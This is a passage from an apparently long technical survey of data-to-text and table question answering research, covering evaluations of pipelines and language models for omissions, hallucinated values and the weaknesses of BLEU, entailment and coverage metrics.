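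A different way of calculating BLEU might explain part of the gap, but there is a similar gap in ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. Zhao and colleagues' T5 scored 35.5, compared with 47 for T5-small in the original study.

TAG-QA's lead on BLEU shrinks from 16.2 points to 1.3 when it is compared with the published T5-large, which had no access to Wikipedia text. T5-large scores higher on ROUGE-L, with 53 to TAG-QA's 49.4. Later work, including *TableMaster*, has continued to use the stronger baseline.

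The comparison between sets of cells is less affected because the same weak model wrote all the answers. The ranking of the three selectors probably holds. But TAG-QA's cells beat the full table by only 2.1 PARENT points, and a better-trained T5 might have used the full table well enough to close that gap.

### What the raters preferred

Three people rated answers to 100 questions for faithfulness, fluency, correctness and adequacy on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. Zhao and colleagues published one overall score for each system. The BLEU scores in the table are for the complete TAG-QA system and for the other systems without Wikipedia text.

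| Text | Design | Overall rating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 4.94 | – |
| TAG-QA | Pipeline | 3.93 | 31.8 |
| UniLM | End-to-end | 3.88 | 17.6 |
| T5 | End-to-end | 3.81 | 15.7 |
| BART | End-to-end | 3.67 | 7.6 |
| TAPAS | Pipeline | 3.38 | 14.5 |
| MATE | Pipeline | 3.30 | 14.3 |

TAG-QA scored highest, but only by 0.05 points over UniLM and 0.12 over T5. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error. If the scores of individual answers typically differ from their average by about one point, an average over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.1, so the top three are too close to rank. TAG-QA's larger lead of 0.55 over the TAPAS pipeline is unlikely to be due to chance.

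TAG-QA had twice T5's BLEU score, but raters barely preferred its answers. They also preferred BART's answers to those of the TAPAS pipeline, although BART's BLEU score was about half as high. The raters' overall score combines fluency with the other three qualities, so it can't show whether TAG-QA stated fewer false facts than T5 or left out fewer necessary ones.

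## 2023 to 2025: prompted models that answer directly, plan first or run a program

Chen had shown that a large language model, GPT-3, could answer questions about a table from a prompt, without training on the task. Prompting also made pipelines easier to build, because the same model could plan, write a program or produce the final text, depending on its instructions.

Some studies from this period use linked facts as input, as in WebNLG, and others use whole tables. Only the studies with whole tables test content selection.

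### Linked facts: GPT-4 with and without a plan

Osuji and colleagues used newer models to repeat the WebNLG comparison by Castro Ferreira and colleagues. They trained Flan-T5, a version of T5 that follows instructions, on WebNLG, but gave GPT-4 only five examples of each task. Both models wrote directly from the facts and also worked in the original five-step pipeline, where handwritten rules produce the final sentences. GPT-4 also worked in a three-step pipeline, where it ordered the facts, grouped them into sentences and wrote the text itself.

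GPT-4o, a related model, checked 120 texts from each of four systems for errors. Two of the researchers also rated how well 100 samples expressed the data, from 1 to 7, without knowing which system had written each one. Higher scores are better in every column.

| System | Omissions | Additions | Wrong numbers | Wrong entities | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, five steps | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 6.19 |
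| Flan-T5, end-to-end | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 6.86 |
| GPT-4, three steps | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-4, end-to-end | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

The paper doesn't define the error scores, but each is probably the share of texts without that error. If so, about 62 of the 120 texts from the Flan-T5 pipeline left something out, compared with 17 when Flan-T5 wrote directly. For GPT-4, the figures are about eight and four, a difference that could be due to chance.

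The two pipelines in the table differ in length as well as in model, and length greatly affected GPT-4's BLEU score, which was 41.4 end-to-end, 40.2 with three steps and 10.7 with five. In the five-step pipeline, GPT-4 had to write templates with placeholders and grammatical labels, and the rules can't repair a badly formed template. In the three-step pipeline, it wrote from the grouped facts themselves, so an unusual order did little harm. Its order matched the human one for only 37% of inputs, although many inputs have several acceptable orders.

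Unlike the end-to-end Transformer of 2019, the newer end-to-end models didn't fail on subjects missing from the WebNLG training data. Flan-T5's BLEU score fell only from 53.1 to 49.7 on such subjects, and GPT-4's was slightly higher on them than on the familiar ones. Flan-T5's direct texts scored about ten BLEU points higher than GPT-4's, although GPT-4o found fewer omissions in GPT-4's texts.

### Fewer additions, more omissions

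In a later pipeline, DCU-ADAPT-modPB, Flan-T5 ordered and grouped the facts and GPT-4 wrote the text. Its developers entered it in the 2024 GEM shared task, a competition in which systems described sets of two to seven linked facts.

The organisers made three versions of the inputs. One contained true facts, such as Barack Obama's birth year, 1961. Another replaced names with others of the same kind, so that Lady Gaga was born in 1961. The third used invented names and values, such as Wonyer Lator, born in 4397. A model that relies on facts from its training data should do worse on the altered and invented facts than on the true ones.

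Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) reported the human ratings in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*. For each version, crowdworkers scored 180 texts per system from 1 to 7, with at least two raters per text. The table gives average scores for English texts generated from the WebNLG-style inputs.

| System | How it worked | No omissions | No additions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
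| SaarLST | Rules, then Mixtral-8x7B | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.89 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.72 | 5.47 | 4.81 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules, then Mistral-7B | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.73 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral-7B, end-to-end | 5.44 | 5.38 | 5.82 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Flan-T5, then GPT-4 | 5.33 | 5.62 | 6.12 |
| OSU CompLing | Llama-2-7B, end-to-end | 4.77 | 4.64 | 5.29 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then T5 | 4.59 | 4.50 | 5.25 |

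DCU-ADAPT-modPB ranked first for avoiding additions but fifth for avoiding omissions. Its lead on additions over the next three systems isn't statistically significant, but it omitted significantly more than the top two. Four LLM judges ranked it similarly, first on additions and sixth on omissions.

The rule-based system was close to the top on both measures of accuracy, but raters found it the least fluent. DCU-NLG-Small also generated its text with rules, then paraphrased it with a small T5 model. Its texts were more fluent than the purely rule-based system's, but much less accurate.

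*DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) compares the system's score of 5.33 for omissions with a human average of 5.57. The human average doesn't match the organisers' results. The organisers had people rate human-written texts only for the true facts, where those texts scored 5.14 and DCU-ADAPT-modPB scored 5.42.

DCU-ADAPT-modPB scored lowest for avoiding omissions when the facts had been altered, with 5.21, compared with 5.42 on true facts and 5.35 on invented ones. Other systems also did worse on altered facts. Across all the English inputs, including a second set drawn from Wikidata, SaarLST fell from 5.99 on true facts to 5.72 on altered ones, but the rule-based system fell only from 5.60 to 5.57. The rule-based system doesn't use outside knowledge about real people such as Lady Gaga, so its small drop suggests that raters weren't simply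 marking down sentences they knew to be false. The language models probably left out or changed more of the altered facts.

### The planner that dropped facts

Huidrom and colleagues examined the output of the planning steps and found that Flan-T5 sometimes dropped facts, which then never reached GPT-4. They didn't count how often this happened. The ordering network in the 2019 GRU pipeline also dropped facts.

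A test with a stronger planner suggests that planning doesn't have to cause omissions. *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?* (Osuji, Timoney and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 for every step. One copy of the model assigned the work, three others ordered the facts, grouped them and wrote the text, and further copies checked each result. Work that failed a check went back with comments, and each step had at most three attempts.

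Three of the researchers rated 100 WebNLG texts from each system from 1 to 7, without knowing the source.

| System | No omissions | No additions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 plans, GPT-4 writes | 6.39 | 6.98 |
| GPT-4.1, end-to-end | 6.97 | 6.98 |
| GPT-4.1 plans, writes and checks | 6.98 | 6.97 |

The planned GPT-4.1 texts were as complete as the direct ones. The checks and the newer writing model may have helped, but the earlier three-step GPT-4 pipeline also omitted little, without any checks. A weak planner therefore seems to explain the omissions better than the division into steps does.

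Planning brought no measurable benefit over direct writing either. WebNLG may be too easy to reveal a benefit, since both GPT-4.1 systems scored almost 7 out of 7. The test texts have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

### Tables: one question split into five

Whole tables give a plan more to do. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPERA*, a different team from the one behind TAG-QA, built a system that splits a question into smaller ones and answers each with a program. Their first example asks which company earns the highest profit in the oil and gas industry, and how it compares with the most profitable company overall. The table lists ten companies in order of revenue, including these four:

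| Rank | Company | Industry | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walmart | Retail | 13,510 |
| 4 | National Petroleum | Oil and gas | 4,575 |
| 5 | Sinopec Group | Oil and gas | 6,205 |
| 6 | Apple | Electronics | 57,511 |

In the paper's example of a direct answer, the model names National Petroleum, with a profit of $4,575 million, and Walmart, with $13,510 million. It copies both profits correctly, but both companies are wrong. Each is the first suitable company in the list, which is sorted by revenue, so the model may have treated the list as sorted by profit.

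TaPERA works through the same question in several steps:

1. A language model, the planner, splits the question into smaller questions.
2. For each one, the model writes a Python program, and a computer runs it on the table. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again.
3. The model turns each result into a sentence.
4. The planner reads the answers and either accepts the plan or revises it.
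5. The model writes the final answer from the accepted questions and answers.

The first plan for the profit question has three parts: the top oil company, the top company overall, and "Compare these two companies." The programs correctly find Sinopec and Apple, but the comparison only notes that they belong to different industries. The planner then replaces that vague request with questions about each company's profit and the difference between them. The final answer gives Sinopec's profit as $6,205 million and Apple's lead as

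57,511 − 6,205 = 51,306

Without the revision, the answer would have been faithful to the table but would have left out the comparison of profits that the reader asked for.

### What planning and programs each contributed

Eight people rated answers from 1 to 5 on FeTaQA and on QTSumm, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables with reference answers averaging 68 words. They judged 250 answers from each system on each dataset, and all 1,078 of TaPERA's answers on QTSumm. Every system used GPT-3.5. The coverage rating rewards including all the necessary information and also penalises irrelevant detail.

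| System | Faithfulness, FeTaQA | Faithfulness, QTSumm | Coverage, FeTaQA | Coverage, QTSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, one example | 3.91 | 3.46 | 3.80 | 3.64 |
| Blueprint (plans once, no programs) | 3.77 | 3.57 | 3.94 | 3.72 |
| Dater (selects part of the table, uses queries) | 3.92 | 3.76 | 3.75 | 3.61 |
| TaPERA | 4.18 | 4.01 | 4.10 | 3.99 |
| TaPERA without programs | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 3.88 |
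| TaPERA without revising the plan | 3.95 | 3.74 | 4.06 | 4.04 |

TaPERA had the highest faithfulness on both datasets, and its advantage over direct answers was larger on QTSumm, where answers are longer. It also covered more of the needed information than the competing systems, even though its QTSumm answers averaged 52 words, compared with 83 for direct answers.

Its faithfulness came more from the revisions than from the programs. On FeTaQA, removing the revisions lowered the rating by 0.23, while removing the programs lowered it by only 0.07. If individual ratings vary by about one point, differences below roughly 0.2 could be chance, so the FeTaQA result doesn't show that the programs helped. On QTSumm, removing the programs lowered the rating by 0.19. Code may help most with longer answers, because they need more calculations.

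The paper says that removing any component reduced both faithfulness and coverage, but its results show that coverage on QTSumm rose slightly without revisions, from 3.99 to 4.04.

### A correct calculation on the wrong column

A program reads the whole table and doesn't make arithmetic slips, but it can carry out the wrong instructions perfectly. The paper's own sample program contains such an error. The question is which country has won the OGAE Video Contest more than once, and the table includes these columns:

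| Year | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | France | Turkey Istanbul |
| 2004 | Portugal | France Fontainebleau |
| 2005 | Ukraine | Portugal Lisbon |
| 2006 | Italy | Turkey Izmir |
| 2007 | Russia | Italy Florence |
| 2008 | Russia | Russia Moscow |

The program should count the entries in the country column and return any that appear more than once. This would give Russia, the winner in 2007 and 2008. But the code uses the "City" column, where all six entries are different, so it returns "None".

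The prompt includes an instruction to return "None" when the table doesn't contain the answer. Text written from this result could omit Russia or wrongly state that no country has won twice. If the city column had contained only the host countries' names, Turkey would have appeared twice and the program would have returned it as a repeated winner. The same coding mistake can cause an omission or a hallucination, depending on the data.

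TaPERA's automatic repair wouldn't help, because the program runs without crashing. The sample is also part of the prompt for writing programs. If the printed version matches the one used in the experiments, the prompt included this faulty sample every time GPT-3.5 wrote a program.

A filter can fail in the same way. In the FeTaQA table about the submarine U-60, two ships have the fate "Sunk" and a third has "Sunk (mine)". A query that adds up the tonnage of ships whose fate is exactly "Sunk" returns

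1,787 + 1,401 = 3,188

The correct total is 7,561, but the filter missed the 4,373-ton *City of Kobe*. A sentence written from the result would give the wrong total and omit a ship, even though the query copied every value correctly.

On QTSumm, 234 of TaPERA's 1,078 answers scored 3 or lower for faithfulness or coverage. Evaluators traced 180 of them at least partly to the program step, 77 to the plan and 12 to the final writing, with some answers counted more than once because they had several causes. GPT-3.5 was therefore fairly reliable at turning results into sentences, and most of the errors arose earlier, in getting those results.

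GPT-4, a better model, handled 82 of the 180 failures correctly when it wrote the programs. For the 77 faulty plans, people rewrote the smaller questions and the system answered again. Coverage improved in 59 cases and got worse in seven, while faithfulness improved in 42 and got worse in 15.

### Making the selected rows visible

A reader can inspect which data a program selected. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (2024) describes Plan-of-SQLs, which makes this easier by working in small steps. A model writes a plan in plain language, then turns each step into a query in the database language SQL. Each query produces a new table, which the next step uses. For the U-60 question, if the first step kept only the sunk ships, the resulting table would have two rows instead of three, so a reader could spot the missing ship before the system added anything up.

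Plans written in plain language can be misunderstood, as with TaPERA's request to "compare" two companies. SPaGe, a system from *Beyond Natural Language Plans* (2025), uses a structured plan instead. It converts the steps into SQL, records which steps depend on others, and runs the independent ones in parallel. It outperformed earlier systems on three summarisation benchmarks. A structured plan can clarify how steps depend on each other, but a step's query can still name the wrong column.

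### When the scores prefer the other answer

On QTSumm, human raters preferred TaPERA to direct answers for both faithfulness and coverage, but the direct answers scored higher on automatic metrics. TaPERA's BLEU score was 14.6, compared with 20.5 for direct answers with one example. A trained checker based on TAPAS accepted 76.6% of TaPERA's answers and 89.4% of the direct ones.

To find out why, the researchers examined 100 pairs in which people preferred TaPERA's answer but most automatic scores were higher for the direct one. In some, TaPERA had added a correct inference that the reference lacked. In others, the question was ambiguous, or the reference was repetitive or didn't fit the question. The TAPAS checker doesn't use references, but it was trained only on single-sentence statements, so it is less suitable for paragraphs.

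In *Revisiting Automated Evaluation for Long-form Table Question Answering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues collected 2,988 human-annotated examples and found that existing automatic scores correlate poorly with human judgements of faithfulness and coverage.

### Error rates on new tables

Another weakness of tests on old Wikipedia tables is that a language model may have been trained on the tables or on sentences about them. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), Kasner and Dušek avoided this problem by collecting new data from public online sources. They also asked people to mark errors in the generated text word by word. *FreshTab* likewise collects new tables from Wikipedia.

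Its developers collected tables from pages that were created, or covered events, between February and May 2025, after the models' training data ended. One set of 100 tables had the same mix of subjects as an older benchmark, with 73 about sport. Another set of 200 was evenly divided among sport, politics, culture and other subjects. The models read each whole table and wrote short claims about it, with no separate selection step.

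Crowdworkers checked claims about 50 tables from each set, with five claims per table from each of four models. The table shows how many incorrect or misleading statements they marked per 100 claims.

| Model | Older tables | New tables, same subjects | New tables, balanced subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 27 | 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 36 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 34 | 34 |
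| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43 | 36 | 38 |

Even the lowest rate is about one error in every four claims. Most of the errors contradicted the table. Across all 3,000 claims, annotators marked 795 statements as incorrect and 195 as impossible to check. Yin and Wan had found a similar pattern in smaller pretrained models.

Some errors came from misunderstanding what a table covered. One model claimed that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at the Sudbury Film Festival, but the table listed only *Bird*'s awards. Copying the right cell wouldn't prevent this error, because the claim depends on films that aren't in the table. Other models confused rows with columns or misread headings.

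Annotators found fewer errors on the new tables than on the old ones, but the models also made safer claims about the new tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D." On the old tables, they more often counted or compared values, as in a claim that three episodes had ratings above 16%. The lower error rate therefore doesn't show that the new tables are easier to read.

The developers also used TAPEX, a model trained to check claims against tables. When the prompt specified the kind of claim to write, TAPEX accepted fewer claims about the new tables than about the old ones. The drop wasn't statistically significant for any of the six models tested when the new tables kept the old mix of subjects, but it was significant for four when the subjects were balanced. Much of the apparent effect of new data therefore came from including fewer tables about sport.

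The correlation between TAPEX and the annotators was only 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An LLM judge based on Llama 3.3 reached 0.53, which is much better but still too low to rely on for individual claims.

Texts about a single row avoid some of these difficulties. In *StructText*, Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had a model choose groups of related columns and then write a separate text for each row. They report strong factual accuracy and little hallucination across 71,539 examples. In their printed example, however, the input gives Apple's total assets as $36.33 billion and the text gives $344.085 billion. The input may be misprinted, since the example is meant to show exact copying.

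Neither of these tasks starts from a reader's question. A model in *FreshTab* can choose an easy fact and ignore the rest of the table without this counting as an omission. The *FreshTab* error rates therefore measure hallucination in direct writing, but not how often a direct answer leaves out something the reader needed.

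## 2026: how often language models misquote or skip table values

*FreshTab* measured hallucinations but not omissions. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for both in responses from nine language models. They define a data referencing error as a failure to find and cite table content correctly, and distinguish two kinds.

An incorrect citation is an error in a single value, where the response gives a wrong value, takes one from the wrong row or column, or makes one up. In one example, a model gave the name of an award as "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", which came from the organisation column. The award was "Best Supporting Actress".

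Omitted information means that a response leaves out part of a set of values it should give in full, such as every row or every team with more than five wins. In the paper's example, a model listed all the rows of a table except the one for "Oct 23".

In practice, the study checked for omissions only where a response tried to list all the rows or all the items that meet a condition. The TAPAS answer that named the runner's country but not his placing would not count as an omission, because it doesn't try to list anything. Many answers that cover only part of a question are therefore not counted as errors in the rates below.

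### Grading with the correct answer supplied

The LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the table, the question, the response and the correct answer, with instructions to ignore faulty reasoning and arithmetic. It checked whether each copied value existed in the table and belonged to the right row and column, and then whether any lists were complete. Reasoning models write long responses and often stop to recheck their work, so Yang and colleagues split these responses at each "Wait" and had the judge grade one piece at a time.

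They supplied the correct answer because the judge otherwise tended to accept a model's mistakes. One question asks which country won the most silver medals, and the table includes these rows:

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | \*7\* | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Austria | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Sweden | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

A model listed the silver medals of all ten countries in the table and got nine right. For the Soviet Union, it gave the 7 from the gold column, so it answered the Soviet Union instead of Sweden. The judge repeated the model's reading of "\*7\*" and found no error when it didn't have the correct answer, but it rechecked the row and found the mistake when it did.

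Three annotators then checked the judge's verdicts on 100 pieces of text and agreed with it 92.67% of the time on average. Yang and colleagues call this near-human reliability. But they drew the sample from a set in which the judge had marked half the pieces as containing errors, whereas most real responses have none. They also don't separate false alarms from missed errors, and missed errors could greatly affect the results for the best models. If the judge wrongly passed 7% of the responses it accepted, a measured error rate of 5.7% would mean a true rate of about 12%.

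Giving the judge the correct answer also makes the check uneven. The judge probably misses more errors in responses that end correctly, because only a wrong final answer prompts a closer look.

### From 6% to 46% of responses

The table gives results for 4,344 WikiTQ questions about Wikipedia tables. The last column shows how many responses with a data referencing error still ended in the right answer.

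| Model | Responses with an error | Correct final answers | Correct despite an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% | 78.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2% | 75.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 43.3% | 23.9% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.3% | 76.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 57.8% | 33.0% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 38.0% | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.0% | 49.5% | 26.9% |
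| Llama4-Scout | 46.5% | 55.7% | 30.7% |

A model's accuracy does not reliably predict how often it makes these errors. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but Qwen3-8B made data referencing errors in more than twice as many responses. Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions. The training raised accuracy by 33 percentage points, but the error rate also rose slightly, from 17.6% to 19.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that citing a table correctly is a separate skill from reasoning about it.

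Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors. But Llama4-Scout, the largest model in the table, did worst, so size doesn't explain the differences between families. Yang and colleagues point out that Llama4-Scout isn't a reasoning model. They also ran a compressed version, which may have added some errors.

They tested Qwen3-8B on four more datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Responses with an error |
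|---|---|---|
| TableBench | Harder table questions | 10.6% |
| SciTab | Judging claims about tables in scientific papers | 14.1% |
| ToTTo | Describing a table in a sentence | 18.5% |
| FinQA | Calculations from company reports | 33.6% |

The FinQA rate may be too high. FinQA questions draw on a report's text as well as its tables, but the judge's printed instructions have a place only for the table. If the judge didn't receive the text, it could have marked values correctly quoted from that text as invented.

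The format of the table made some difference. Qwen3-8B's error rate on WikiTQ was 14.0% with tables in JSON, which labels data explicitly, and 14.3% in Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars. It was higher, at 17.5%, in CSV, which separates cells with commas.

Instructing Qwen3-8B to use only the table and not to omit, miscite or invent anything reduced the share of responses with such errors only slightly, from 14.0% (about 610 responses) to 12.5% (543). Critics, which are models that check a response for these errors while it is being written, can lower the rate further.

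### Errors in the reasoning, not only in the answer

The judge graded the whole response, including the reasoning before the final answer, and counted every response that contained at least one error. These figures are therefore not error rates for the text a reader would receive.

A response that cites many values has more chances to go wrong. If a model cites 30 values and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, the share of its responses with at least one error is

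1 − 0.995^30 = 0.14

That rate happens to equal Qwen3-8B's on WikiTQ. The figure of 30 values is an assumption, because Yang and colleagues don't report how many values each model cited. Without that number, a comparison between a model that writes long reasoning and one that answers briefly partly reflects the length of their responses.

Of Qwen3-8B's 610 responses with an error, 286 still ended in the right answer. A response from SciTab shows how. The claim to check was that certain scores based on "word mover" distances agree best with human judgements of translation, for every pair of languages. For Turkish to English, Qwen3-8B gave these values:

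| Score | Model's value | Turkish–English column | Chinese–English column |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore-F1 | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Wmd-1 | 0.744 | 0.762 | 0.744 |
| Wmd-2 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.740 |

Yang and colleagues mention only the first error, but the second value is wrong too. Both wrong values come from the next column. Neither affects the verdict, because Wmd-2 beats BERTScore with either value. Since the verdict can only be true or false, it is often correct despite a misquoted number, and 65.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses with an error on SciTab were still correct. If the model had been summarizing the same table, both wrong numbers could have appeared in the summary.

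Responses with data referencing errors were more likely to have wrong answers. On WikiTQ, Qwen3-8B was right in 47% of responses with such an error and in 82% of those without one. The judge checked wrong answers more closely, which probably exaggerates this gap. A response with a misquoted value can also be wrong for some other reason.

(The printed share of correct answers among TableBench responses with an error, 13.4%, doesn't fit the other figures in the same row. They imply 18 out of 52, or 34.6%.)

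Rechecking didn't always help either. One table lists 20 results by British track cyclists, 17 of them first places, and the question asks for the number of first places. Qwen3-8B wrote out only 19 rows, omitting a first place, and counted 16. It recounted three times, twice numbering the rows from 0 instead of 1, but skipped a row every time, so an omission led to a false total. Yang and colleagues say that after a first error, a model often relies more on its own earlier text than on the table.

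### True to the table's words, but false

A statement about many rows can be wrong even if every word in it matches the table. Eida, Anand and colleagues tested this in *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) with a task called STAT-TO-TEXT. Four models each wrote 20 statements about each of 100 invented tables, using words such as "all", "most", "some" and "no". GPT-5.5 generated the tables, which cover subjects such as health, sport and farming and have 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns each.

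Every statement of this kind relates two sets of rows. In "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200", the first set, R, contains the patients older than 60. The second set, S, contains the patients with cholesterol above 200. The rules for four common words are:

- "All" is true if every row in R is also in S.
- "Some" is true if at least one row is in both.
- "No" is true if no row is in both.
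- "Most" is true if the number of rows in both is more than half the number in R.

In one of the tables, six patients are older than 60, with cholesterol values of 223, 198, 245, 179, 178 and 233. Three of the six values, exactly half, are above 200, so the statement gpt-oss-120b wrote is false. Checking whether its words and numbers appear in the table would not reveal the error.

Each model also wrote a Python program to check its own statements. It received only the column headings and the statements when it wrote the code, so that it could not tailor the program to particular values. Eida and colleagues then had people check the statements for 30 tables per model. In the table below, a grounded statement mentions only columns, categories and values found in the source table.

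| Model | Grounded | True, by program | True, by people (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B mentioned only things in the table, but fewer than half of its statements were true by its own program's count. A check for unmatched names, like the one Liu, Zheng and colleagues used on biographies, would have given it a perfect score.

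The true share is probably somewhat higher than 48.7%, because the programs rejected some correct statements. On the sampled tables, Llama 3.1 8B's programs accepted 46.7% of its statements, while people accepted 56.3%. One program treated "most" as "all" and rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because a single employee had 3.8. Another rejected the claim that all players are guards, centres or forwards, listing all 15 players as exceptions even though each played one of those positions.

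Across the four models, people and programs disagreed on 211 of 2,400 statements. In 172 of these, the program rejected a true statement. The weaker models wrote worse statements and worse programs, so the program results exaggerate the gap between them and the stronger models. The gap between the smallest Llama model and gpt-oss-120b is still 40 percentage points when people judge the statements.

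Some tables are also missing from the results because a model ran out of space while reasoning or its program failed. The results for gpt-oss-20b cover only 78 of the 100 tables, so its score is too high if the missing tables were harder.

### What row and column coverage measure

Eida and colleagues also measured how much of each table the statements used, with two formulas:

Row coverage = rows that at least one statement refers to ÷ all rows

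Column coverage = columns that at least one statement refers to ÷ all columns

A value counts as a reference to its column, so a statement about "diabetes" covers the column for diagnosis.

The cholesterol table has 15 patients and eight columns: patient number, diagnosis, age, two blood pressure readings, cholesterol, body mass index (BMI) and smoking. Two of gpt-oss-120b's statements about it are:

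- If a patient is a smoker, their cholesterol level is at least 182.
- If a patient is a non-smoker, their diastolic blood pressure is at most 91.

Assuming that a statement covers the rows its subject refers to, the first covers the five smokers and the second covers the other ten patients.

| Statements | Row coverage | Column coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 5/15 = 33% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Both | 15/15 = 100% | 3/8 = 38% |
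| All 20 | 15/15 = 100% | 7/8 = 88% |

Only the patient number goes unused, and few readers would need it. Two sentences are enough for perfect row coverage, as is a single sentence beginning "All patients", but they report almost nothing about any particular patient. Average row coverage was between 93% and 100% for all four models, and column coverage between 88% and 96%, but these scores don't show that the models included most of the important information. Under the formulas as defined, a false statement also counts as much as a true one.

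A true statement can still mislead. gpt-oss-120b wrote that no smoker has a BMI below 22.5, but no patient in the table has a BMI that low, so the sentence suggests a difference between smokers and non-smokers that doesn't exist. Onderková (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, counts such claims as misleading because they imply that something is special to one group when it also holds for others. Her example is "Alice has two cookies" when Bob also has two.

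Alizade, Kong and Maity (2026), in *SciTables*, found a related kind of omission in descriptions of tables from computer science papers. Five open-weight models often reported individual entries correctly but left out the main finding. One table compares two methods of detecting objects in images. According to the paper it came from, one method scored 28.0 on near objects, 9 points higher than the other. One model's description lists both scores, 28.0 and 19.0, among ten others, but not the difference.

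Models appear to omit more when their output is compared with an excerpt from a paper, because researchers add explanations that no table contains. Alizade and colleagues had GPT-5.3 write fuller summaries of 1,000 tables to use as references instead. Output from one model, Aya, scored 0.82 for similarity in meaning against these summaries and 0.74 against the original text, so some of the apparent omissions came from the choice of reference. Table size had a larger effect. Against the papers' own text, every model's similarity score fell from between 0.73 and 0.80 on small tables to below 0.50 on large ones.

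### More examples in the prompt, less support from the table

In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) found that including worked examples in a prompt can make the generated text more similar to the reference text but less well supported by the table.

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap, while most language models write from left to right. Merimi and colleagues tested two diffusion models, LLaDA and the much smaller MDLM, on 500 examples from ToTTo. The input contained only the highlighted cells, and the prompt included up to ten similar tables with their reference sentences.

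Merimi and colleagues measured faithfulness with a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to follow from its source. The entailment score is this probability averaged over all outputs. The table shows results for LLaDA and for a version they trained further on ToTTo.

| Examples in the prompt | LLaDA, BLEU | LLaDA, entailment | Trained on ToTTo, BLEU | Trained on ToTTo, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
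| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 | 24.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 22.0 | 0.55 |

With five examples, LLaDA's BLEU score nearly doubled, from 11.3 to 22.0, with most of the gain coming from the first example. Entailment fell from 0.78 to 0.52, then rose slightly with ten examples. The highest BLEU score in the study, 24.2, came with one of the lowest entailment scores for either version of LLaDA.

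These errors may occur because the reference text includes names that are missing from the input. One input contains only a year (2016), a film title (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn). Alma Jodorowsky, who played Evelyn, is named in the reference but not in the input. LLaDA generated the name Maisie Williams, and the version trained on ToTTo generated Colin Hanks. In another case, the Indian actor Mohanlal is named in the reference but not in the input, and both versions invented a different actor.

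ToTTo normally also supplies the title of the Wikipedia page, which is probably where these names came from. Without the title, the reference sentences in the prompt still show the model that a description should name an actor, even when the input doesn't identify one. Models trained on WikiBio's references learned to invent occupations in much the same way, but here a few examples in the prompt were enough, without any training.

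This also means the entailment scores partly measure a flaw in the set-up. A model that wrote "Mohanlal" would match the reference and be right about the film, but its sentence still wouldn't follow from the input. The scoring model also can't reliably distinguish unsupported statements from contradicted ones. It gave both invented names a probability above 0.999 of contradicting the table, even though the table doesn't mention an actor.

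Merimi and colleagues also read 30 outputs per model, generated with three examples in the prompt. They judged 47% of LLaDA's outputs faithful, and 27% of those from the version of LLaDA trained on ToTTo. With so few outputs, that difference could be due to chance. The two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, had no faithful outputs and often drifted to other subjects. For the *Kids in Love* input, GPT-2 described a township's population.

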